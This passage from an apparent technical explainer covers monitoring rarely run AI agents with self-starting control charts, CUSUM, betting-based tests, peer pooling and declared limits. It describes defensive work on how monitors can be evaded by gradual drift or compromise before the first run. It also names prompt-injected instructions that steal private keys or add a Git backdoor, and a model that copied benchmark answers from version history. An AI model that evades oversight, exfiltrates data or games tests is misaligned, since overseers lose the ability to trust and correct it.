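where F is the cumulative probability under a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ finds the point on the standard normal distribution with the same cumulative probability. This is the calculation behind the prediction limits, expressed on another scale. Q answers the question "how many standard deviations from the mean would this run be, if we knew the mean and the spread?"

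For the invoice agent's 13th run, T is 3.5. Multiplying by the square root of 12/13 gives 3.36, which is higher than 99.7% of values from a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. Q is the same point on the normal distribution, about 2.7. Bourazas sets the alarm limit at 3.023, and about one normal run in 400 would have a Q above 3.023 or below -3.023. The run, with 470 records, passes because its Q is within those limits.

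The chart starts with the third run, but for the first few runs it can detect only enormous changes. A run 3.5 standard deviations above the average of earlier runs gives a Q of only 1.2 if it is the third run and 1.9 if it is the fifth. To trigger an alarm, the fifth run would have to lie more than 10 standard deviations from the average, the fourth about 23, and the third about 310. If the first two runs averaged 400 records with a standard deviation of 20, the third could read 6,600 records without triggering an alarm.

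Q values are more useful when combined. As long as an agent's ordinary runs are independent and normally distributed, their Q values are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, whatever the agent's true mean and spread. A team can therefore add the Q values from the 5th and 13th runs, even though their baselines used different amounts of data.

Hawkins used this property in the self-starting cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. The chart keeps a running total,

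C = max(0, previous C + Q − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Normal runs have an average Q of zero, so subtracting k each time keeps pulling the total back towards zero. A lasting rise makes most Q values positive, and the total climbs.

Suppose the invoice agent begins to read 440 records every month from its 13th run. Each run is only two standard deviations above the old average, so limits on single runs would probably never flag it. The Q values for the first four of these runs are 1.75, 1.50, 1.34 and 1.22. The chart raises an alarm on the fourth if its total starts at zero and it uses k = 0.25 and h = 4.5, as Bourazas does in an example. It would take about nine runs to detect a rise to 420 records. In Quesenberry's simulations, single-run limits took an average of 44 runs to detect a rise of that size, even when the limits were known perfectly. The chart is faster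 partly because these settings produce more false alarms, about one in 105 normal runs compared with one in 370 for Quesenberry's limits.

### How the baseline absorbs a change

The Q values in that example fall even though the agent reads 440 records every time. After each run, the chart adds that 440 to the history, which raises the average and widens the spread. By the 24th run the average has reached 419, and another run with 440 records has a Q of only 0.8. If the chart has not raised an alarm by then, it becomes less and less likely to do so. Bourazas calls this shift absorption.

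Detection is slower when the change comes early. Suppose an agent's first four runs averaged 400 records with a standard deviation of 20, and it then moved to 440. The alarm would come only on the eighth run after the change, which is two years for a quarterly agent. If the team knew the true mean and spread, it would come on the third run after the change. *Predictive ratio CUSUM (PRC)* (Bourazas, Sobas and Tsiamyrtzis, 2023) describes self-starting methods as having little time to react to a lasting change, especially at the start.

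Someone who wants to misuse the agent could evade this check by gradually increasing how much it reads, so that each run looks ordinary next to the ones before. A compromise is even harder to detect if it happened before the agent's first run, because the agent's whole history is then abnormal and shows no change.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline once monitoring begins, as Ross (2026) does in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, so that new observations cannot redefine normal behaviour. This works well with a long reference period, but with 12 runs it makes the baseline's errors permanent. In about one history in five, the average of 12 runs is at least a quarter of a standard deviation too low. A simple CUSUM with k = 0.25 would then eventually raise a false alarm, even though the agent had not changed. Ross reduces this problem by including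 uncertainty about the baseline in his calculations and choosing the alarm threshold from simulated normal futures. This avoids excess false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

One advantage of rarely run agents is that they leave more time to investigate between runs. Bourazas advises teams to react quickly to the first signal, investigate, and restart the chart with the earlier normal data. A factory may produce hundreds of parts during an investigation, but a team with a monthly agent has a month to examine a borderline run before the next one. The team can therefore keep a run out of the baseline until somebody has explained it. But it should not leave runs out merely because they are unusual, since removing the extremes makes the estimated spread too small, and later normal runs then look abnormal.

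### Starting with an expectation

Another way to reduce absorption is to build the team's expectations into the chart before the first run. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* (Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, 2022) does this with a Bayesian version of the self-starting chart. The team states what it expects of the agent and how sure it is, and the chart combines this with the runs so far to predict the next one.

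For instance, the owner of the invoice agent might expect the mean to be about 400 records, with a standard deviation of 30 for that estimate, and might know that individual runs vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 20. After one run with 400 records, the three-standard-deviation limits for the next run are 322 and 478. After four runs that average 400, they are 334 and 466. With both the mean and the spread unknown, the corresponding limits were 194 and 606, so the improvement looks large.

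Nearly all of it comes from knowing the spread, which four runs can't establish, rather than from the expectation about the mean. If the owner had no idea of the mean but knew that the spread was 20, the limits after four runs would be 333 and 467. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* also covers the case where both the mean and the spread are unknown. In that case, with no prior information, its chart starts with the third run.

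The prior information can come from old data, such as the runs of an earlier version of the same agent. The chart gives each old run a reduced weight, typically one divided by the number of old runs, so 24 old runs together count as one new run. This is cautious, but a team with only four new runs gains little, because the old data adds the equivalent of only one more.

A strong expectation also slows the baseline's drift after an undetected change. But if the expectation was wrong, the baseline takes longer to match the agent's actual behaviour.

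*Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* focuses on single extreme runs. To detect lasting changes, Bourazas and colleagues' 2023 chart compares how well each new run fits two predictions, one for an unchanged agent and one for an agent whose mean has moved by a chosen amount. It adds up the logarithm of the ratio of the two fits for each run, much as the CUSUM adds up Q values. Bourazas recommends using both charts together.

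### How much depends on the first few runs

With a self-starting chart, the average number of normal runs before a false alarm is exactly the same as if the team had known the agent's true mean and spread, according to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019). Quesenberry's simulations showed that charts with limits from a short learning period lack this property.

Like the conformal guarantee, however, this one holds only on average over possible histories. In 2015, Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer examined how much the time between false alarms varies among users who start self-starting charts with different initial data. They found significant variation, but surprisingly little compared with charts that estimate their limits once and keep them. The difference is probably because a self-starting chart keeps correcting its early errors. A team relying on an agent's own numbers is therefore better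 off with a self-starting chart than with limits fixed after a short learning period, provided that somebody checks each run before it joins the baseline.

To use any of these charts, the team must also know the shape of the distribution. Bourazas points out that the team cannot check this without a separate learning period, and that a wrong choice directly affects the false-alarm rate. His notes include alternatives that use ranks and work for any continuous distribution, but these require at least 50 initial observations, which would take more than four years to collect for the invoice agent.

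### Adding up evidence across runs

Ranks can be useful with fewer than 50 runs if the team combines them over time. The invoice agent's 13th run was the highest so far, which had a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%, if the runs were exchangeable. Suppose the 14th run reads 480 records, a new high. The probability of that was 1/14. The order of the first 13 runs gives no information about where the 14th will rank, so the two events are independent, and the probability of both is 1/13 × 1/14 = 1/182, or about 0.55%. The probability of three new highs in a row is 1 in 2,730.

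Two runs therefore get well below the 7.7% floor for a single run, still without assuming a normal distribution.

This calculation is valid only if the team decided in advance to look at runs 13 and 14. In practice, it would look at every run and notice any suspicious sequence. A bet solves this problem. Suppose the team stakes one euro before the 13th run that the run will set a new record. An unchanged agent would set one with probability 1/13, so fair odds return 13 euros for a win. If the team wins and stakes all 13 euros on another record in the 14th run, at odds of 14, a second win returns 182 euros. This amount is the inverse of the probability calculated above, and it measures the evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed.

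The odds are fair, so the team cannot expect to profit from an unchanged agent, whatever it stakes and whenever it stops. This is why the team may check its winnings after every run. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever turning one euro into 20, it could stop at 20 and profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the probability that winnings starting from one euro ever reach 1/α euros is at most α. An alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely during the agent's life.

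Staking everything is reckless, because the first ordinary run leaves the team with nothing. If the team stakes half its money each time, a record on the 13th run turns one euro into 7, and a record on the 14th turns that into 52.50, which is above the 20 euros needed for an alarm. If the 14th run is ordinary and the 15th sets a record, the team has 28 euros, which is also enough. But after ten ordinary runs in a row, half stakes would leave less than a tenth of a cent of the original euro, and the team would have to win back that loss before it could detect a later change. Stakes of 10% lose less during ordinary runs but need four records in a row to turn one euro into 20. The team has to choose between reacting quickly to an early change and still being able to detect a late one.

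Betting that each run will set a record suits an agent whose numbers keep rising. If the agent moves to a higher level and stays there, the second run at that level has only about an even chance of beating the first. The team could instead bet on a record only for the 13th run, then bet that the 14th will be among the top two, the 15th among the top three and the 16th among the top four. The fair odds are 13, 7, 5 and 4. If the team starts with 1 euro, stakes everything each time and wins all four bets, it has 13, 91, 455 and then 1,820 euros. Each win multiplies the money by less than the one before, because the earlier high runs are now part of the history.

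The same arithmetic applies to the emails, for which there was no average or spread. If the agent sent none in its first 12 runs and one in each of the next two, the chance of both emails falling in the last two of 14 exchangeable runs is 1 in 91. The second email makes the first considerably more suspicious, but the supplier records may already have left the company with the first.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to the steps within a run. A separate model scores each step, and the test tracks how much more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If both probabilities are known exactly, no other valid bet grows faster on average in runs that fail. Across six datasets and three agents, the test stayed closer to its target false-alarm rate than the alternatives did.

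In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from examples, and Sadhuka and colleagues used a few hundred. They also set the alarm threshold from successful runs, and they need 59 to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With fewer, the procedure sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. The invoice agent has 12 runs and no known failures, so a bet on ranks is more realistic because it needs no examples of failure.

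### Repeated checks and slow detection

Unlike a fair bet, an ordinary significance test does not protect against the extra false alarms that come from checking repeatedly. *agentnorm*'s developer measured this by simulating a monitor that flags 1% of runs and an agent that never changes. After every run, he tested whether the share of flagged runs had risen above 1%. Each test had a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%, but 35% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm over 10,000 runs. When he tested only once, at the end, 4% did. The library's own alarm, which works like the bets above, also checked after every run, and it gave a false alarm in 3% of the simulations.

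An agent that runs monthly would take 833 years to reach 10,000 runs, so repeated checking on that scale is a problem for few rarely run agents. Over the first 35 monthly runs, or almost three years, the ordinary test has only about an 8% chance of a false alarm. A team with one monthly agent can reasonably worry less about checking too often than about how long it takes to detect a change.

In simulations where the share of flagged runs rose from 1% to 2% after 100 normal runs, the library's alarm took a median of 879 further runs to detect the increase. The invoice agent runs monthly, so that would take 73 years. When the increase came after 1,000 normal runs, the median delay was 1,460 runs, because a longer normal history counts as evidence that nothing is wrong. The ordinary test was faster, but the 350 runs it needed in the first case would still take the invoice agent 29 years.

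A better alarm would not help much. Even a bettor who knew both rates and exactly when the change happened would need about 765 runs on average to turn one euro into 20. Flags are so rare at either rate that most runs provide almost no evidence. Measurements such as record counts provide far more, which is why the CUSUM could detect a rise from 400 to 440 in four runs. A team that monitors a rarely run agent should therefore add up the measurements as well as the alerts.

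The simulations also assume that the monitor flags exactly 1% of normal runs. Without assuming a distribution, the invoice agent would need 99 runs to set a threshold that does this. A company with 200 monthly agents could pool their flags and collect 879 runs in under five months, enough to detect a doubling of the flag rate across the whole fleet. But if only the invoice agent's rate doubled, the fleet's rate would rise only from 1% to 1.005%.

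## Borrowing from similar agents

A fleet's past runs can help set a baseline for a single agent, even though the fleet's pooled alerts reveal little about that agent. Suppose the company has 100 subsidiaries, and each runs its own copy of the invoice agent once a month. The copies share software and instructions but read different suppliers' invoices. After a year they have completed 1,200 runs. If the company then sets up a new copy for a newly bought subsidiary, that copy will have only two runs after two months, but its owner already knows from the earlier runs how much such agents vary from month to month, which tools they use and how rarely they send emails.

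Two runs give almost no information about how much a new copy's record counts normally vary. If the copy's first two runs averaged 400 records with a standard deviation of 20, limits that flag 0.27% of normal runs would let the third run read more than 6,100 records. If the other copies show that the standard deviation is 20, the limits for the third run are about 327 and 473, slightly narrower than the limits of 320 and 480 that the original invoice agent got from a year of its own runs.

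A peer group is a set of agents similar enough to a given agent to inform its baseline. The peers' average can easily be a worse guide than the agent's own, but a team can take the spread from the peers and the average mainly from the agent.

### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling estimates an agent's normal behaviour from a weighted average of its own runs and its peer group's. The agent's own runs get more weight as they accumulate. The weight also depends on how much an agent's runs vary around its own mean (standard deviation σ) and how much the true means differ between agents (standard deviation τ).

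The team can estimate both from the 100 copies. It first calculates the variance of each copy's 12 runs around that copy's average, then averages these variances over all copies. If this gives 400, σ is 20. Next it calculates the variance of the 100 averages, which might be 133. Chance accounts for σ²/12, or 33, of this, because an average of 12 runs differs from the agent's true mean. Subtracting 33 leaves 100, so τ is 10.

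After n runs, the weight on the agent's own average is

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and the estimate of its true mean is w · x̄ + (1 − w) · μ, where x̄ is the agent's own average and μ is the peers' average.

The peers' average carries as much weight as σ²/τ² of the agent's own runs. In this example σ²/τ² is 400/100, or 4, so the agent's own average and the peers' average count equally after four runs. If the copies' true means differed more, with a τ of 40, the peers' average would count for only a quarter of a run.

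| Own runs | Weight on own average, τ = 10 | τ = 20 | τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 12 | 75% | 92% | 98% |

The same two numbers give limits for the next run. Its variance around the estimate is σ² + 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²), which is σ² + τ² for a copy that has never run. If the peers average 400 records and τ is 10, the three-standard-deviation limits for a new copy's first run are 333 and 467. An agent judged only by its own runs needs 30 runs to get limits that narrow. With a τ of 40, the limits for the first run would be 266 and 534.

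### The invoice agent's 13th run

After 12 runs, the invoice agent no longer needs much help with its average, but its standard deviation is still typically off by about a fifth. An estimate from 1,200 runs by 100 copies is typically off by about 2%, if the copies all have the same true spread. The team can then treat the standard deviation of 20 as known and use a multiplier of 3 instead of 3.85:

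400 ± 3 × 20 × √(1 + 1/12)

This gives limits of about 338 and 462 records. The 13th run, with 470 records, was within the limits based on the agent's own history but now triggers an alert, at the same target false-alarm rate of 0.27%. The chance that a normal run would be at least this far from the average falls from one in 160 to about one in 1,300. Pooling the average as well would move the limits by less than one record if the peers also averaged 400.

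The alert depends heavily on the spread that the peers provide. If their standard deviation were 23 instead of 20, the run would pass.

If the copies also differ in how much they vary from run to run, the spread needs partial pooling too. The team can take a weighted average of the agent's variance and the peers' variance, counting the peers' variance as some number of extra runs. In this example both standard deviations are 20, so the pooled standard deviation is also 20 and only the multiplier changes. Counting the peers' variance as only about 12 runs is enough for 470 records to trigger an alert.

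### Small counts and yes-or-no events

A normal distribution suits numbers in the hundreds, but not small counts such as how often the agent retries a failed database query. The usual model for these is the gamma-Poisson. Each agent has its own average rate, and its counts follow a Poisson distribution around that rate. The rates of different agents follow a gamma distribution with mean a/b. If an agent has made S retries in n runs, the estimate of its rate is

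(a + S) / (b + n)

so the peers' average is worth b runs, and the weight on the agent's own average is n/(n + b).

Suppose the peers average two retries per run and this average is given the weight of 10 runs, so a is 20 and b is 10. After a new copy has made two runs with one retry in total, its estimated rate is 21/12, or 1.75 retries per run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the next run would need at least eight retries to trigger an alert. After 12 runs with six retries in total, the estimate is 26/22, or 1.18, and six retries in the next run would trigger an alert.

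Heard, Weston and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Methods for Social Networks*, used models of this kind to monitor how often people appeared together in news stories. Their 131 weeks of data included a two-week server outage at the end of the first month. Because they had started with a deliberately vague gamma distribution, counts near zero still seemed plausible after a few weeks of data, so the monitor missed the outage and flagged the period just after it. When they repeated the analysis with all the data at the end of the study, it flagged the outage. With a starting distribution based on similar networks, the monitor might have caught it at the time. A team with a monthly agent can also recheck the early runs as more data comes in, with almost no effort.

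For events that either happen in a run or don't, such as sending an email, the matching model is the beta-binomial. The agents' email probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean a/(a + b), and the peers' knowledge is worth a + b runs. After n runs, of which E included an email, the estimate is

(a + E) / (a + b + n)

If the peers send an email in 2% of runs and we give that rate the weight of 50 runs, a is 1 and b is 49. After the invoice agent's 12 runs without an email, the estimate is 1/62, or 1.6%. Without the peers, and with all probabilities equally likely at the start, the estimate was 1/14, or 7%. Using the peers also lowers the 95% upper bound from 22% to 4.8%. A new copy with two runs and no emails has an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9%.

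The figure of 50 runs has to come from how much the peers differ. Suppose two of the 100 copies email on every run and the other 98 never do. The average is still 2%, but after 12 runs without an email, the invoice agent almost certainly belongs with the 98. If the peers' record counts as only half a run, which roughly fits this pattern, the estimate is 0.01/12.5, or one in 1,250. A monitor that flags actions with an estimated probability below 1% would then flag an email on the 13th run, but it would not if the record counted as 50 runs, which gives an estimate of 1.6%. A team that knows only the peers' average email rate can't tell which weight is right.

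### Peer groups in security monitoring

Security products already compare people with their colleagues. IBM's *Defined Peer Group* describes a model that groups users by job title, department or a custom category, and raises a user's risk score when their activity differs significantly from the group's. The model needs at least two groups of five or more users and seven days of data. Five is very few for partial pooling, because an estimate of τ from five agents is at least as uncertain as an estimate of σ from five runs.

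In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022), Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues measured how much using peer groups reduces the number of alerts. Securonix, a vendor of behavioural monitoring, funded the study. The data covered 27 days of successful Windows sign-ins by 7,504 users at one company. For each hour a user was active, the researchers counted how many different machines or services the user signed in to. They fitted six models to the first 20 days and flagged any count in the last seven days above a model's 99% limit.

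They formed some groups from personnel records and others by applying four clustering methods to the sign-in data. The table gives the share of observations flagged using the personnel groups and using the groups from a Gaussian mixture, the clustering method that did best in the two most detailed models.

| What the model allowed for | Personnel groups | Gaussian mixture groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one rate for everyone) | 1.10% | 1.10% |
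| Hour and day, without groups | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Group | 0.70% | 0.69% |
| Group, hour and day | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| The same, plus sign-in protocol | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| The same, with the protocol's effect partially pooled across groups | 0.61% | 0.57% |

The best models cut alerts in the test week from about 4,800 to 2,500. Adjusting for the hour and day achieved three-quarters of this reduction without any peer groups. Only the last model used partial pooling, which made almost no difference to the alert rate and only linked groups to each other. None of the six models estimated a separate rate for each user, so the study tests peer groups but not the mix of own and peer data that a rarely run agent needs.

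The researchers also had no record of any attacks, so fewer alerts might mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Raising the threshold would reduce alerts too. They excluded users with fewer than 10 observations in the first 20 days, which would probably exclude an agent that runs once a month.

Some evidence on real intrusions comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers took over 91 accounts during a month-long exercise. Turcotte, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection*, looked for these accounts with the kind of algorithm that shops use to recommend products. The algorithm learns 10 numbers for every user and every computer from a month of sign-ins. Multiplying a user's numbers by a computer's and adding the results gives the expected number of sign-ins by that user to that computer. Users who sign in to similar computers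 get similar numbers, so nobody has to define groups of similar users, and one user can resemble several sets of colleagues.

Of the 9,232 accounts, 91 had been taken over. The 100 accounts ranked most anomalous included 25 of these, compared with about one in a random selection. The other 75 were false alarms. A second version, which used the programs people ran instead of the computers they signed in to, found only four of the compromised accounts. Predictions were much worse for the least active users, and the researchers removed anyone who did not appear in the training month. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) reports better predictions from an extended version of the model.

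Peer data can also help with first-time actions, such as the invoice agent's email. In 2017, Tang, Hu and Lin of Exabeam tested whether a recommender system could cancel alerts about a user's first access to something. If similar users had accessed it before, the system treated the new access as expected. Lin (2022) reports in *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* that, for sign-ins, remote file and printer access, and network zones, the system could cancel close to half of the false alerts while keeping almost all of the malicious ones. For programs run on a user's computer, cancelling half of the false alerts also cancelled about 10% of the malicious ones.

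However, the malicious cases were artificial. The researchers paired users with, for example, things that neither they nor their peers had ever accessed, and these cases are the easiest to detect by comparison with peers. Someone who steals an account and uses it to open what the victim's colleagues open every day would be much harder to detect. The system also left out users who had accessed very few things, and kept all their alerts. A rarely run agent would probably be one of these users, so its owner would get no reduction in false alarms.

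*Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (Larroche, Mazel and Clémençon, 2021) describes a model that gives a new user or computer the average profile of its type, scores its first day against that profile, and then updates the profile with a penalty for moving away from the average. In the version tuned for detection on Los Alamos data, this penalty was only a ten-thousandth of the one that kept established users close to their own past profiles, so newcomers' profiles soon reflected mainly their own data. A busy account may produce enough events for this in a day, but the invoice agent runs only once a month.

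The most relevant test for AI agents comes from *agentnorm*, an open-source monitoring library. Its developer fitted the checks to one set of agents and then applied them to a real agent outside that set. The check for unfamiliar tools flagged 100% of that agent's normal runs, because every tool the agent used was new to the check. The check on data volume, which already used partial pooling, raised no false alarms.

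The developer then chose one of three rules for each check. The checks on data volume, call order and unfamiliar tools pool information from other agents. The check on whose data a run touched needs no history, because it compares the run with the agent's access permissions. The check on the number of calls raises no alerts until the agent has its own history. After this change, none of the unseen agent's normal runs triggered an alert, and the library still detected all the simulated attacks.

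The result shows that pooling can prevent large numbers of false alarms, but it comes from one deployment with only tens of real runs. If there were 30 runs, zero alerts would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%. The simulated attacks were also easy to detect. The developer varied the strength of the pooling 64-fold and still detected every attack, so the test can't show how much weight peers should get.

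### The athlete biological passport

Anti-doping authorities have been making this kind of judgement since 2008. They take occasional blood samples from an athlete and decide whether the latest one is abnormal for that person. One Olympic medallist gave 46 samples in seven and a half years, or about six a year, which is more often than a quarterly agent runs but less often than a monthly one.

*Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (Sottas, 2007) describes a method that compares each reading with the athlete's earlier ones. The model starts with a distribution of how individuals in the population differ and updates it with each new reading. The limits for the first sample therefore come from the population, and they become more specific to the athlete with each later sample.

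Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *The Athlete Biological Passport*, show how this worked for an elite cyclist. The initial limits for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, were 124 and 172 grams per litre. After nine tests they had narrowed to 121 and 150, so a reading of 160 would have been within the limits at the first test but above them by the end. His profile contained many abnormal readings, and the authorities convicted him of doping.

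Haemoglobin readings vary more between people than within one person (τ is larger than σ), so partial pooling soon gives an athlete's own average more weight than the population average. *From population to subject-based limits of T/E ratio to detect testosterone abuse* makes the same point about a urine test for steroids, and criticises laboratories for applying a single screening limit to everyone.

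A flag from the model only starts an investigation. According to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, the limits for single readings should flag at most 1% of normal samples, and a separate test on the last two to five readings should flag at most 0.1% of normal sequences. The flags go to a unit that manages the passports and can consult experts. Some review is necessary because an athlete who never dopes has about a 35% chance of at least one flag in 43 samples if each has a 1% chance of being flagged.

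*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, which defends the medallist, reports that two of his 43 valid haemoglobin readings were outside his individual limits, one of them after a legal blood donation. None were outside the population's limits. Individual limits are more sensitive than population limits, but they also flag readings that would be unremarkable in somebody else, which can make the review difficult.

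*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports that the passport had contributed to more than 180 rule violations by 2022. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* notes that it is less sensitive to repeated small doses. Limits on single runs are similarly poor at detecting gradual changes in an agent. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) have proposed a version that judges several steroid markers together instead of one at a time. A monitor could likewise judge the invoice agent's record count and email together.

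The passport is good evidence that partial pooling can work in practice with few measurements per individual. But Sottas and colleagues rely on the stability of human physiology, which takes generations to change, whereas an update can change all 100 invoice agents at once.

The peers have to vary about as much as the individual being judged. *Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes* reports monthly blood samples taken over a year from 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 moderately trained people. The skiers' readings varied more from month to month, probably because training and altitude affected them more. Limits based on the other group's spread would have been too narrow for the skiers. The invoice agent has the same problem if its true standard deviation is 26 and its peers' is 20. The limits of 338 and 462 would then flag about 2% of its normal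 runs, eight times the intended rate.

### When the peers mislead

Job titles and departments are convenient for grouping people, but people in the same department may behave very differently. Securonix's *Detecting Anomalies In Windows Authentications Using an Hierarchical Bayesian Framework* gives the example of a manager, whose sign-ins look nothing like those of the people who report to them. Agents with the same label can differ just as much, since one "finance agent" may reconcile invoices while another pays salaries.

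Partial pooling offers some protection when a group is too broad. If somebody adds payroll agents that read 5,000 records per run, τ increases and the invoice agent's own average gets almost all the weight. The team loses the benefit of peers, but the broad group does little harm to the estimated average. The spread and the email rate have no such protection if the team copies them from the group. Suppose the group consists of agents that chase late suppliers and send emails in 40% of runs, and the team gives that rate the weight of 50 runs. After 12 runs without an email, the estimate for the invoice agent is still 20/62, or 32%, so the monitor would treat an email full of stolen records as routine. Teams therefore need to check, separately for each feature, whether peers are alike before borrowing from them.

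An agent can also differ from the other members of the right group. Suppose one copy works for a small subsidiary and reads an average of 300 records per run, while the other copies average 400 and their means have a standard deviation (τ) of 10. After four runs, partial pooling gives an estimated mean of 350 for this copy, with limits of 286 and 414. About a quarter of its normal runs would fall below the lower limit, while a run with 400 records would pass despite being five standard deviations above the copy's true mean.

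*Identifying outliers in hierarchical models* (2007) distinguishes between members that are extreme within a group and "divergent" ones that do not seem to belong to it. The small subsidiary's copy is divergent. Its first run is already 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction for a new copy based on its peers' data, so the team can notice the conflict before pooling its data with theirs. Somebody then has to find out whether the subsidiary is small or the agent is failing to read some of the subsidiary's records.

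Another solution is to allow for subgroups in the model. Some people lack a gene that affects how they excrete testosterone, so limits based on a single population are misleading for the urine test. The passport's model for this test treats the gene as an unknown and estimates from an athlete's readings which group they probably belong to, so no genetic test is needed. A monitor could similarly treat large and small subsidiaries as two groups and use an agent's first runs to decide between them.

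Peers are least useful when they share a fault. If a software update contains a hidden instruction to email supplier records, all 100 copies may start doing so in the same month, and each will look normal next to the others. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of AI agents and highlights actions that are more common in one group than in the rest. On a coding benchmark, it flagged a model that was copying answers from the project's version history. When the maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each. The copying stood out because one model did it much more than the others, and the tool would have found no difference if all of them had done it equally often.

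For the invoice agents, a comparison with the past would still work. The 100 copies normally send about two emails a month between them, so 100 emails in one month would stand out clearly. The new runs would need to stay out of the peer baseline until somebody has explained them. Otherwise the peers' email rate would rise from 2% to 22% within three months, and the emails would start to look normal. Comparing the copies with their peers would not help if all of them had been emailing supplier records since their first run.

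## Checking a run against declared limits instead of history

Even if all 100 invoice agents had been emailing supplier records from the start, someone who knew the company had never allowed them to send email could have raised the alarm after a single run.

Declared limits are written rules about what an agent may do, which its owner sets in advance instead of deriving them from its history. The invoice agent's history is too short to show how often it normally sends email, but its owner can decide before the first run whether it may send email at all. If the owner forbids it, the first email is a breach, regardless of what the agent did before.

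Checking a run against declared limits works as well for an agent that runs once a quarter as for one that runs every hour. Unlike a learned baseline, the limits don't shift when the agent changes gradually, and they still apply if an attacker took over the agent before its first run.

### Writing the limits

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, divide an agent's limits into four parts, B = (D, T, S, H): the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task, and how long it may keep going. The function φ(a_i, B) equals 1 if the action a_i breaks any of these limits and 0 if it doesn't. A run with n actions stays within the limits only if

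φ(a_1, B) + φ(a_2, B) + … + φ(a_n, B) = 0

The formula contains no mean, spread or number of past runs.

The owner of the invoice agent might allow it to access one subsidiary's invoices and supplier records, and to use a database query, a matching tool and a report writer. The owner might limit its task to reconciling last month's invoices, not paying or correcting them, and require it to start on the first working day of the month and stop after filing its report. The email on the 13th run would then break the limit on tools, and a run that started two weeks early would break the limit on time. The owner could also list permitted destinations, such as the company's own file server, and require steps to happen in a certain order, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order before marking it as reconciled.

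*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) divides such rules into prohibitions and obligations. A monitor can raise an alert as soon as the agent takes a forbidden action, but it can't tell that the agent has missed an obligation, such as matching every invoice, until the run ends. Agents can often do a job in several acceptable ways, so *AgentSpy* reports a score for obligations and leaves the verdict to a developer. A team needs both kinds of rule, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the model that overstepped its limits least often, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of its tasks.

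Declared limits work well for checking whose data the agent touched, because the company's access permissions already define what is allowed. *agentnorm*'s data access check also relies on these permissions. Declared limits work equally well for tools, destinations and credentials, but much less well for deciding how much data is too much. A cap of 1,000 records per run would allow the 470 records. A cap of 450 would catch them, but the owner could only base that number on the 12 past runs, so it would be a statistical limit set without a proper calculation.

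Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a similar case. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This may break no explicit policy, and only the number and repetition of the calls are unusual.

Sometimes the task determines how many records the agent should read. If the agent should read each of the month's invoices once, and the accounting system lists 470 of them, then 470 is the right number. If the system lists only 400, an agent that read 470 has read 70 too many. This check doesn't need any history, but it needs a count of invoices that the agent can't influence.

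### Fixed rules on scope

Vendors already sell ways to enforce such limits. AWS lets a company specify which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, including amounts and regions. A gateway outside the agent's code checks every action that passes through it, so the check works the same way however the agent was built.

Bühler and colleagues tested how much fixed rules can detect. Their tool, AgentSpy, runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact a server) made by the agent and every program it starts. An agent's own log can miss the calls made by those programs. In one of their examples, an attacker adds a script that uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check the user expected. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show that the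 script opened the keys and connected to an outside server.

AgentSpy's rules prohibit four kinds of behaviour: reading credentials and secrets, changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting untrusted servers. The rules are the same for every task. If a task legitimately needs something they prohibit, the team adds it to that task's list of exceptions.

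The researchers planted five attacks in the instructions that agents consult for particular tasks: one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those, or 78%. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs in which no attack took place. AgentSpy didn't need any earlier runs of the agent to do this. Zero false alarms in 32 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, and the uncertainty is even greater because those runs covered only five tasks.

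All four missed runs involved the backdoor. The script added a malicious address to the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, and the agent could later have sent the code there. The settings file was in the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write. A rule against adding new addresses would have caught the change, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

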